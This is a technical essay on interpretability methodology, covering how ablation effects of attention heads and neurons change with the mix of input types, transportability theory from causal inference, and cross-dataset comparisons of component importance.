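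There are exceptions in both directions. A collapsible ratio that is the same in every type needs no weighting. A difference can also depend on everything that predicts the outcome. This happens with the earlier ablation that makes one in six correct answers wrong, and with inputs where the loss is already close to zero. The result is therefore less useful for language models than it first appears, because a variable that strongly predicts the intact loss may well modify the effect too.

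Weighting by an unnecessary variable also increases the variance of the estimate, by an amount that Colnet and colleagues calculate in a 2022 paper. Suppose that half of the source but only 5% of the target is informal text, that informality is unrelated to repetition, and that head A has the same effect on formal and informal text. Weighting by formality as well as repetition then multiplies the variance by Σ_v q_v² / p_v = 0.05² / 0.5 + 0.95² / 0.5 = 1.81, where v runs over the two levels of formality. The standard error rises from 0.013 to 0.017, and the expected result stays the same.

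| | Distribution differs between source and target | Distribution is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Modifies the effect | Weight by it, or the average is biased | Optional, but improves precision |
| Does not modify the effect | Leave it out, because it only adds variance | Makes little difference |

A researcher may not know whether formality modifies the effect. Leaving it out would bias the average by 0.45 times the difference between head A's effects on formal and informal text, because the share of formal text changes by 45 points. Weighting by formality lowers the mean squared error if that difference exceeds about 0.026. This threshold is small compared with head A's interaction of 1.9, so with 1,000 passages it is usually safer to include a variable that plausibly matters.

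If the necessary variables still define too many types, a regression can replace the separate averages. UC Davis' *Standardization and the Parametric G-Formula*, a set of notes on Hernán and Robins's textbook, explains the method for medical data. For ablation, the researcher would fit a regression that predicts d(x) from the variables, apply it to each input in a sample from the target, and average the predictions. The regression can estimate the effect for a rare type, such as long informal passages in Portuguese, from more common inputs that share some of its features. The estimate will be biased if the regression omits an important combination of variables or has the wrong form.

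### Plotting influence against the mixture

When the target shares are uncertain, a researcher can plot the average effect for every possible mixture. With two types, each head's plot is a straight line joining its effects on the two types. The lines for heads A and B cross where repeated text makes up one-sixth of the mixture, and the line for head C crosses zero where it makes up a quarter.

A range of plausible shares gives a range of averages. If repeated text makes up between 3% and 12% of the target, head A's average lies between 0.16 and 0.33 and head B's stays close to 0.41, so head B ranks higher throughout the range. If the range is 10% to 30%, head A's average lies between 0.29 and 0.67, so either head could rank higher.

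Crossing points should be reported with intervals too. With 500 passages per type and the standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.0 from the earlier example, the 95% interval for head C's average includes zero at every share of repeated text from about 16% to 34%. Reporting only that the sign changes at 25% would make the boundary look much sharper than it is. For the point where two heads' averages are equal, the interval should be computed from the difference between the heads on each passage, because both were measured on the same text.

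A single line can't show every mixture of three or more types, but the highest and lowest averages are still easy to find. The highest comes from setting each share to its lowest plausible value, then giving the remainder to the type with the largest effect until it reaches its upper limit, then to the type with the next largest, and so on. For example, if head A has an effect of 0.6 on code, and the plausible shares are 5% to 15% for repeated text, 20% to 40% for code and 50% to 75% for prose, the highest average is 0.15 × 2.0 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.56. Giving the remainder to the types with the smallest effects first produces the lowest average, 0.295.

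Engineers and scientists face the same problem when they rank a simulation's uncertain inputs by their Sobol' indices. A total Sobol' index is the share of the output's variance that would remain if every other input were known, and it depends on the probability distribution assumed for the inputs. In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) search for the change in that distribution that moves the indices most. They divide the range of inputs into boxes, compute how an index responds to changing the probability of each box, and recalculate all the indices by reweighting the existing simulation runs. They reject any change that makes the relative sampling error more than 1.5 times as large.

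Some sensitivity indices keep roughly the same size when the input distribution changes, while others keep only their relative importance. In a simple linear example, all the indices shrink as the inputs become more correlated, but their relative sizes stay the same. In a model of atmospheric convection with six uncertain parameters, two parameters were clearly the most influential, but neither the size of their indices nor their relative importance was certain. Another parameter had little influence under any of the distributions tested. An ablation study could sort heads in the same way, into those with a stable average effect, those with only a stable rank, and those that are unimportant on every plausible mixture.

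The same model shows how such a check can give false reassurance. After Hart and Gremaud made high values of one parameter rare, all the indices appeared robust. None of their boxes divided that parameter's range, so the method could test only very small changes in the distribution. To test larger changes, they had to add divisions along that parameter. A mixture curve has the same weakness if the types leave out an important variable, because it shows only the effect of changing the shares of the chosen types.

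An average ablation effect is linear in the shares of the input types, so filling up the types in order finds its exact extremes. A Sobol' index is a ratio of variances and depends on the distribution in a more complicated way, so Hart and Gremaud need an approximate search. In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), they recommend starting with a wide distribution so that existing runs can represent many alternatives. For ablation, this advice means measuring plenty of inputs of the rare types.

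### What to report

To recalculate an average effect for their own inputs, readers need the effect on each input type, its standard deviation, and the number of inputs. They also need each type defined in enough detail to sort new inputs the same way. Researchers should list the source and target shares separately and state how they obtained them and how many inputs they classified.

The metric and the replacement value belong next to the effects, as do the intact and ablated averages for each type if the measure is not a mean difference. Per-input effects are also worth including if space allows, because they let other researchers divide the inputs differently or compare two heads passage by passage.

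For head A, the main results would fit in a short paragraph:

Replacing the head's output with its mean over a fixed sample of pretraining text raises the loss by 2.0 nats per token on repeated text (95% interval 1.91 to 2.09) and by 0.10 on prose (0.07 to 0.13), measured on 500 passages of each. In a corpus with 5% repeated text, the average increase is 0.195 (0.17 to 0.22). This average rises by 0.019 for each additional percentage point of repeated text, and exceeds head B's average when repeated text makes up more than about 17% of the corpus.

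## Carrying an effect over to inputs that were not measured

Standardization assumes that the type effects are the same in the target as in the source, and the source data can't show whether they are. A researcher who can't run the ablation on the target's inputs needs another reason to accept this assumption, and causal inference has a theory of when it is justified.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if researchers can work it out for a new population from an experiment in the old population and observations of the new one. They complain that researchers usually list threats to generalization instead of stating the assumptions that would permit it, because stated assumptions invite criticism.

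### When to reweight and when not to

Pearl and Bareinboim begin with a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in every age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the result for New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

In this formula, x is a treatment (not an input, as in d(x)), y is an outcome and z is an age. The notation do(x) means that experimenters assign the treatment, and the asterisk marks New York. The outcomes at each age come from the trial, and the distribution of ages comes from New York's records. With mean loss as the outcome, the standardized average Σ_g q_g d_g is the difference between the formula's results for the ablated and the intact network.

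Now suppose the records contain people's language skills instead of their ages. Skill has no influence on the treatment or the outcome, but it is correlated with age, and New Yorkers have different skills from Angelenos. The two cities may have the same age distribution, with New Yorkers acquiring the skills earlier in life. The Los Angeles average then applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. Alternatively, New Yorkers may be older. The Los Angeles average is then wrong for New York, and reweighting by skill generally won't correct it fully, because New Yorkers will tend to be older than Angelenos with the same skill.

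The data could look identical in the two cases, since nobody recorded age. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that which formula to use depends on why the populations differ, which we can't learn from the populations' statistics alone.

In their last example, z is something the treatment itself changes, such as a patient's cholesterol level. Once doctors know that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers sell other products that lower it, so a later population may respond differently to the original drug. If the only change is in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and nothing else influences both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, the correct formula is

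P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

The weights now come from the cholesterol levels of people in the later population who take treatment x, so treated and untreated people get different weights.

A similar problem arises if a researcher sorts a language model's outputs, rather than its prompts, into types. Suppose that short answers contain one error on average and long answers three, whether or not a component is present. Suppose also that ablating the component raises the share of long answers from 20% to 60%. Ablation doesn't change the mean number of errors within either length, so a weighted average of the two effects is zero whatever the weights. But ablation raises the overall mean from 1.4 errors to 2.2, because it produces more long answers. Sorting by prompt avoids this mistake because ablation can't change the prompt.

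### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim represent these cases with selection diagrams. They take an ordinary causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and add a node S with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. A variable's mechanism is the function that determines it, together with the background factors that feed into it. Omitting the arrow from S to a variable therefore assumes that the two populations share that variable's mechanism. If S had an arrow into every variable, we could learn nothing about the new population from the experiment in the old one.

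A set of variables Z permits transport if it satisfies the condition

Y ⊥ S | Z, X

in the diagram without any arrows into the treatment X. In words, once someone knows Z and the treatment, knowing which population a person comes from reveals nothing more about the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. If the treatment doesn't affect any variable in Z, and researchers have measured all of them, the formula from the first example applies.

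When the cities differ only in their ages, the path runs from S through age to the outcome, and holding age fixed blocks it. When they differ only in how early people acquire language skills, S and age both have arrows into skill. The path is already blocked at skill, where the arrows meet, so no adjustment is needed. Holding skill fixed would unblock the path, so reweighting by skill introduces error. An arrow from S into the treatment makes no difference, because the experimenters assign the treatment.

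The criterion is cautious because it allows any variable to modify the effect. If researchers know that some variables don't, more results will carry over. They also need to know where the two populations might differ. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) makes the same point about clinical trials, where deciding whether a result carries over requires subject-matter knowledge because the data may not settle it.

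### What stays the same in a fixed network

If the weights and the replacement value are fixed, a network's loss depends only on the input and on whether the component is ablated. S therefore has an arrow into the input but none into the loss. This makes the full input S-admissible, so the per-input effect d(x) is the same wherever x occurs. Clinical researchers cannot assume this, because two patients with identical records can still differ in ways nobody recorded.

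The guarantee is of little use by itself, since almost every passage in the target will be new. Using complete inputs as types would satisfy the condition on effects but violate overlap. Coarse types such as repeated text make overlap easy to achieve, but they leave open a path from S through the rest of the input to the loss. The effect on a type in the target is

d*_g = Σ_x P*(x | g) d(x),

where P*(x | g) is the share of input x within type g in the target. This equals the source effect d_g if the type contains the same mix of inputs in both places, or if the differences in the mix are unrelated to the effect. A label such as "repeated text" is therefore more like language skill than age. The network never receives the label, only the text to which it applies.

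### Changes in shares and changes within types

The difference between the target average I* and the source average I(p) has two parts:

I* − I(p) = Σ_g (q_g − p_g) d_g + Σ_g q_g (d*_g − d_g).

The first sum is the change due to the shares, which standardization predicts. The second is the change within types, which standardization misses.

Suppose that 5% of the source and 50% of the target is repeated text, and that head A's effect on repeated text is 2.0 in the source but 1.2 in the target. Its effect on prose is 0.1 in both. Standardization predicts a target average of 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, but the true average is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65. The average rises by 0.455 from the source to the target, from 0.195 to 0.65. The change in shares contributes +0.855, and the change in the effect on repeated text contributes −0.40.

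With 500 source passages of each type, the 95% interval for the predicted average runs from about 1.00 to 1.10. This interval is based on the standard error, which accounts for sampling error in the source effects but not for a difference between the source and the target.

Standardization can also rank the heads incorrectly. If head B's effects are the same in both places, head A needs more than 30% repeated text to have the larger average, rather than the predicted 17%. At 20% repeated text, standardization predicts 0.48 for head A and 0.42 for head B, but the true average for head A is 0.32.

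The change within repeated text could come from the length of the repeated strings. Suppose head A has an effect of 2.4 on long repeats and 0.4 on short ones. If 80% of the repeats in the source are long, their average effect is 2.0. If only 40% of the repeats in the target are long, their average effect is 1.2. Treating long and short repeats as separate types removes the error. The target is then 20% long repeats, 30% short repeats and 50% prose, so the estimated effect is 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65.

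A researcher who hasn't thought of length can still limit the possible error. Let w be the number of times more common a passage is within the target's repeated text than within the source's. The mean of w over the source's repeated passages is 1, and the change in the type effect is the covariance between w and d(x). Hence

|d*_g − d_g| ≤ SD(w) × σ_g,

where SD(w) is the standard deviation of w and σ_g is that of the per-input effects, both within the source's type g. In the example, w is 0.5 for long repeats and 3 for short ones, so its standard deviation is 1.0. If head A's effects on repeated text also have a standard deviation of 1.0, the type effect can change by at most 1.0. The actual change is 0.8. On prose, where the standard deviation is 0.3, a shift of the same size could change the effect by at most 0.3. Effects that vary little within a type are therefore safer to carry over,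 provided the target doesn't contain passages of a kind that the source lacks.

Checking 50 repeated passages from the target would reveal the problem in this example, because the difference of 0.8 would be nearly five standard errors.

### Types that were never measured

If the target includes a type of input that the source lacks, the data are consistent with a range of average effects over the target. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) points out that restricting the target to types found in the source avoids this problem but changes the question being answered. Medical researchers also sometimes stop adjusting for the variable that lacks overlap, which is safe only if omitting it causes little bias. For a neural network, this might mean merging code with prose and assuming that ablation has the same effect on both. The paper instead proposes using a simulation model to estimate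 the effect on the missing type.

The range is easy to calculate if the missing effect has known limits. Let u be the missing type's share of the target, m the average effect over the rest, and L and U the lowest and highest possible effects on the missing type. Then

(1 − u)m + uL ≤ I* ≤ (1 − u)m + uU.

Suppose that 20% of the target is code and that ablation lowers accuracy by 3 points on the other 80%. If the intact model gets 70% of the code questions right, ablation can change its accuracy on code by anything from −70 to +30 points. The overall change is therefore between −16.4 and +3.6 points. The range is 20 points wide whatever the intact model's accuracy on code, because code is 20% of the target and the ablated model's accuracy on it can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

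Loss has no upper limit, but it can't fall below zero, so ablation can't lower it by more than the intact model's loss. In the earlier example with 20% code, ablating head A raises the loss by an average of 0.195 on the other 80% of inputs. If the intact model's loss on code is 0.6, the average increase over all inputs is at least 0.156 − 0.12 = 0.036. Ablating head A must then raise the average loss, even though nobody has ablated it on code. Such bounds are useful when a model's developer has published its loss on code but hasn't released the weights needed for ablation.

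To compare two heads, we need a limit on the difference between their effects on the unmeasured inputs. If 5% of the measured 80% is repeated text, head B's average effect there is 0.21 larger than head A's. Head A can have the larger overall average only if its effect on code, the other 20%, exceeds head B's by more than 0.84. Readers may be able to judge whether such a difference is plausible even when they can't guess either effect.

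When there is no firm limit on the unmeasured effect, a researcher can report the average for a range of assumed effects. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) takes this approach in medicine. It separates the well-represented part of the target population from the rest and uses a sensitivity parameter for the rest, so readers can see how much the conclusion relies on an assumption. If head A's effect on code is between its effects on prose and repeated text, its overall average is between 0.176 and 0.556. But its effect on code could be higher or lower than its effects on both.

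### Why fine-tuning breaks the licence

Fine-tuning trains the network further on new data, which changes its weights. This changes the function from input to loss, so the selection diagram needs an arrow from S directly into the loss. No set of input types can block this arrow. Even for an identical passage, d(x) may change, so knowing the new inputs perfectly wouldn't be enough to carry the effect over.

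Pearl and Bareinboim give a simple example with this structure, in which the treatment and S both point to the outcome. The effect in the new population can be calculated only from that population's own data. For a fine-tuned model, this means running the ablation again.

Joshi and colleagues draw on a framework that separates cause variability, where the inputs change but the mechanism stays the same, from mechanism variability, where the mechanism itself changes. It isn't always obvious in practice which kind a change belongs to. A new system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, changes only the input, although it may produce inputs unlike any that were measured. Removing other heads changes the mechanism, since later layers may have used those heads' outputs to compensate for the ablation.

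An effect measured before fine-tuning may still be a good guess afterwards. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) shows how to transport results in medicine when only the relative effect among similar patients carries over, which is a weaker assumption than requiring the outcomes themselves to have the same distribution. Similarly, fine-tuning might lower a model's perplexity on code from 4 to 2, while ablating a head still multiplies it by 1.25. The head's effect on the loss, which is the log of perplexity, would then be unchanged. This needs to be checked on a sample from the new model.

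### Tests on shifted inputs

The theory establishes when an effect must carry over, but not how often findings about real models carry over in practice. Some work, such as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tests whether a circuit works on other variants of its task. Two studies from 2025 also examined whether findings about a model's internals on familiar inputs predict its behaviour on shifted ones.

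Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The shifted test strings had equal counts but were not properly nested, so a model's answers on them showed which rule it followed. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on the kinds of strings used in training, but their accuracy on the shifted strings, scored by the nesting rule, ranged from 0% to 100%.

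Li and colleagues looked for "hierarchical heads", whose attention on familiar strings separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head classified most of the shifted strings by the nesting rule. Of the models that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head.

They then tried to predict whether held-out models follow the nesting rule. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the rule above one that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

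| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor for models similar to those already studied, but they were almost useless for a new combination of depth and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). The internal signs also became less accurate for that combination but remained informative.

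The ablation results were less encouraging. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on shifted strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. It may be low partly because of the ceiling on accuracy, since effects that are nearly all close to zero leave little variation to correlate. Even so, an engineer who tested only familiar strings would have badly underestimated the damage on shifted ones.

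Some ablations improved performance. Sign-matching heads attend to positions in the same state as the end of the string, while violation-detecting heads attend to positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their attention on shifted strings, ablation raised accuracy on those strings in models with sign-matching heads and lowered it in models with violation-detecting heads. When they used attention on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both kinds. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on shifted ones, so measuring attention only on familiar strings would not have identified which heads were harmful.

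A component may also matter only on unfamiliar inputs. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 classified shifted strings by their first symbol, a rule that no model used on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that a mechanism from early in training survives and the rest of the network overrides it on familiar strings. If they are right, ablating that mechanism could have no effect on familiar strings, even though the mechanism decides the answer on shifted ones.

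They repeated the study with 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, 76% followed the correct grammatical rule on shifted sentences. The published precision and recall imply that about 67% of all the models followed it, so the gain is modest. Ablating these heads changed performance on shifted sentences by less than one percentage point. The presence of such a head was therefore a weak sign that a model followed the rule, and there was no evidence that the models relied on these heads to apply it.

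In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers from one model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were correct. They used five tasks and chose ten shifts that lowered the model's accuracy, such as adding typos or changing the language. They tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

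Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known description of how the model solves the task. On two-name sentences, for example, the model has to work out whether the correct name came first or second. The method works as follows:

1. Use familiar sentences to find the part of the model's internal state that carries this position.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and copy that part of its state into runs on familiar sentences that the model had answered correctly.
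3. Check whether those runs now give the name in the copied position. If they do so consistently, predict that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct.

The table compares this method with the model's confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The scores are again AUROC. The price task is to determine whether an item's price is between two limits, and the shift replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign.

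| Method | Price task, familiar | Price task, lira sign | Two names, familiar | Two names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on the familiar price questions, but it lost most of its advantage over chance when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. One exception was an instruction-following task with longer inputs, where confidence scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860. The gains from counterfactual simulation were small on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the only known mechanism common to all the questions is the answer format.

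The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Li and colleagues predict a model's behaviour before it sees any shifted input, while Huang and colleagues run the model on each new input and check whether a known mechanism is still working. Their check could also help with ablation, by grouping inputs according to whether the intact network computes a key variable. Ablation can't change this property of an input, so it could define input types that are closer to the real causes of an effect than labels such as language. Huang and colleagues did not test this use.

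### Could transport criteria predict where model edits work?

Model editing alters a network's weights to change a particular fact or behaviour. Edits often fail to generalize, for instance to rephrased prompts. Joshi and colleagues argue that such failures are predictable consequences of unexamined transport assumptions. They ask whether transport criteria could predict, before an edit, which prompts it should cover, and whether researchers could design edits that carry over better.

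They offer this as a research question and report no test of it. They also say that interpretability research has largely not adopted the tools of transport theory, and that testing their framework's predictions in advance is future work. So far the theory has explained the failures only after the fact, so it is too early to call them predictable.

The criteria alone are unlikely to be enough. The original and edited networks are both fixed, so an edit has the same effect on a given prompt wherever the prompt appears. The difficulty is finding the features of a prompt that determine whether the edit works. Pearl and Bareinboim's condition defines what those features must achieve without identifying them. In a fair test, researchers would name the features and predict the success rate for each type of prompt before making the edit. Their predictions would have to be more accurate than those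 from a simple predictor, such as how closely a new prompt resembles the ones used to make the edit.

Marshall, Thayaparan and colleagues (2021), in *Switching Contexts*, proposed simple predictors of this kind for whole language systems. They defined "transportability" as a system's score in a new domain divided by its score in the original one. One predictor is the share of the new domain's words that are absent from the old one. They tested systems that find names of people, places and organisations, all trained on the same news text. One system, based on the language model ELMo, scored 93.8 on news and 79.4 on Wikipedia, a ratio of 0.85. Another, spaCy, fell from 88.1 to 52.1, a ratio of 0.59. The share of new words is the same for both systems, so predicting the difference between their ratios would require information about the systems themselves.

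## Attention heads and neurons compared across datasets

Some researchers have ablated or scored the same heads or neurons on several datasets, which gives direct evidence of how much a component's importance depends on the input.

### Early comparisons of attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of each attention head to zero, one head at a time, in an English-to-French translation model and in a version of the language model BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence in the translation model, only eight had a statistically significant effect on translation quality when removed individually, and for four of those eight, removal improved it.

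Michel and colleagues then repeated the ablations on a test set from a different domain. In both models, the effects on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one tended to have the largest effects on the other. They took this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important.

If heads' effects on two datasets follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, a third of all pairs of heads rank in opposite orders on the two datasets. The correlation stays the same if every effect on one dataset doubles or shifts by a constant, so it can't show whether effects change in size or sign. In the translation model, the effects varied much more on the second test set than on the first.

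Sampling noise lowers the correlation, so the same value could also occur with no interaction. If half the variance of the measured effects on each test set were noise, the correlation would be 0.5 even if each head's true effect were identical on both. Noise was probably substantial here, since so few heads had significant effects. Correlating the effects on two random halves of one test set would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Since both test sets came from the same task, they provide little evidence about whether the heads matter for other tasks.

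Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, compared attention heads across 14 tasks in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter language model with 4,608 heads. Ablating every head on every task would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how sensitive the loss is to each head. The head rankings were positively correlated for every pair of tasks, but some only weakly. The ranking for ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the rankings for each of two commonsense reasoning tasks, COPA and Winogrande.

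Even so, ReCoRD shared 71% of its top 30% of heads with COPA and 76% with Winogrande, when chance would give 30%. If the rankings were otherwise unrelated, an overlap of 71% would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37. For the correlation to be only 0.13, the rankings of the other heads must differ systematically, for example if the heads in the top 30% for only one task are near the bottom for the other.

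For pruning attention heads, the top of the ranking matters more than the order of the rest. Removing heads in the order of their ReCoRD ranking barely changed accuracy on COPA and Winogrande until half of the heads were gone, but accuracy had fallen sharply once 70% were removed. A ranking from one dataset may therefore be good enough for light pruning on another, but not for heavy pruning.

The rankings also changed with the number of solved examples in the prompt. Bansal and colleagues gave the model zero, one or five before each question. For the same task, the correlation between the rankings with zero examples and with one averaged only 0.39. They also ablated the model's 64 MLP blocks one at a time. With at most one example, removing any single block from the first 30 layers left accuracy about the same or better on the vast majority of tasks. With five examples, some of these early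 blocks were important for most tasks.

Their scores for heads average the absolute value of the gradient over inputs. Michel and colleagues had used the same kind of score for pruning, and found the absolute value crucial because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. But taking the absolute value also hides the sign of an effect. Averaging absolute ablation effects would give the invented head C a score of 0.30 on a dataset with 25% repeated text, although its average effect there is zero. A head that helps with one task and harms another can therefore rank near the top for both.

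### Heads for general, mathematical and code data

In *ALPS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models separately on general conversation, mathematics and code, then scored each head by how far its weights had moved from the original model's. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top 10% of heads for general and code data overlapped noticeably. They suggest this overlap occurs because the code dataset contains many instructions in ordinary language. The heads for mathematics were more distinct, though some heads ranked highly for all three datasets.

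This kind of score shows which heads changed during training, which may not be the ones the model relies on. If a head already works well, its weights might barely change during fine-tuning, even if ablating it would greatly reduce the model's performance. Chen and colleagues present the method as free of data dependency because it scores heads without running any inputs, but the fine-tuned weights still depend on the dataset used for fine-tuning.

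Training only the selected heads and freezing the rest tested whether the scores were useful. Llama-3.2-1B reached an average benchmark score of 29.3, compared with 27.3 when training a random 10% of heads and 26.5 when training all heads. On new datasets from the same three domains, the selected heads also beat random heads, by 3.2 points in the smallest model but by less than one point in the two larger ones. Training on code with the heads chosen for mathematics would test specificity more directly.

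### Whether a head is specific to one task

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ablated attention heads on prompts from six families: arithmetic, number comparisons, digit properties, dates, clock times and facts. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Quirke searched for heads whose removal did more damage on one family than on any other, and combined the top five for each family. Damage is the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. The table gives five of the 18 combinations of model and family.

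| Model and family | Damage to that family | Largest damage to another family |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0.545 | 0.014 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.364 | 0.051 |
| Qwen, clock times | 1.875 | 0.486 |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 |

Quirke classified 13 of the 18 sets as cleanly selective, including the first four in the table, but their selectivity varied widely. The Llama heads for digits had almost no effect on other prompts, while the Llama heads for dates did more than half as much damage to another family as to dates. Each family had only 25 prompts, and Quirke chose from hundreds of heads, so the measured gaps are probably overestimates unless new prompts confirm them.

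One head in Qwen accounted for most of the damage that ablation did to arithmetic. The damage from ablating it was 0.258 nats on arithmetic prompts and at most 0.088 nats on any other prompt family. In a later test, ablating the head lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on 120 arithmetic prompts and by up to 10.0 points on other families, mostly on clock times. Quirke concluded that the head's effect on answers was not specific to arithmetic. The later test used different prompts and a different metric, and either change could explain why the head no longer looked specialized.

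Even a large difference in damage doesn't show what a head computes. Quirke copied the output of the leading head for clock times from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. If the head carried the instruction to add, the answer to the addition should have become more likely. That answer's log-probability rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The head seems to carry general context from the prompt, and Quirke found no head that cleanly transferred a computation in any of the combinations tested.

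Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small checked for noise, which the early comparisons did not. The head rankings from two halves of the copying data had a rank correlation of 0.974, so noise can explain little of the ranking on that task. Huang did not also rank the heads on arithmetic, which could have shown how much the order depends on the task. The experiment tested only whether the five heads chosen for copying were specific to it, and the larger rerun did not support the weak evidence that they were.

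Huang also compared the five heads with random heads from the same layers. This control matters because four of the five were in the first two layers, where any head might affect every kind of text. The five heads had an effect of 0.412 nats on copying, compared with an average of 0.051 for the random heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, heads chosen in the same way did pass the test for task specificity (p = 0.001). Finding an interaction in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model has it, even a closely related one.

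### Language-specific neurons

The clearest interactions involve neurons that matter mainly for one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a way to find them without ablation. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. After rescaling these frequencies to sum to one, they calculated the neuron's entropy,

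H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the rescaled frequency for language k. The entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, this gave about 23,000 neurons.

Setting the neurons for one language to zero raised perplexity on newer Wikipedia articles mainly in that language and changed it little in most others. The exceptions were related languages or ones with similar scripts. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, and removing either set also raised perplexity in the other language. Removing the French neurons also raised it in Spanish. Because the languages were fixed in advance and the test used new text, this dependence on language is not an artefact of testing groups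 on the inputs used to form them.

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) separates neurons specific to one language from neurons that several languages share. It reports that deactivating both kinds damaged the model's performance in a language more than deactivating only that language's own neurons. A search only for neurons specific to one language would therefore miss part of what the model uses to process it.

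### How the average changes with the language mixture

Tang and colleagues published their perplexity results as heatmaps, but they gave exact figures for a related experiment. Llama-2 70B answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The first six numeric columns below give the fall in the average rating when they deactivated each language's neurons. The last three, calculated from the first six, give the average fall for different mixtures of questions. In the mixtures that are half Chinese or half Japanese, each of the other five languages has a 10% share.

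| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese | Equal shares | Half Chinese | Half Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
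| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Which neurons have the largest average effect depends on the mix of languages in the dataset. When each language has an equal share of the questions, the Spanish neurons rank first and the Chinese neurons fourth. The Chinese neurons overtake the Spanish ones when about 31% of the questions are Chinese and the other languages split the rest equally. When half of the questions are Japanese, the Japanese neurons rank first.

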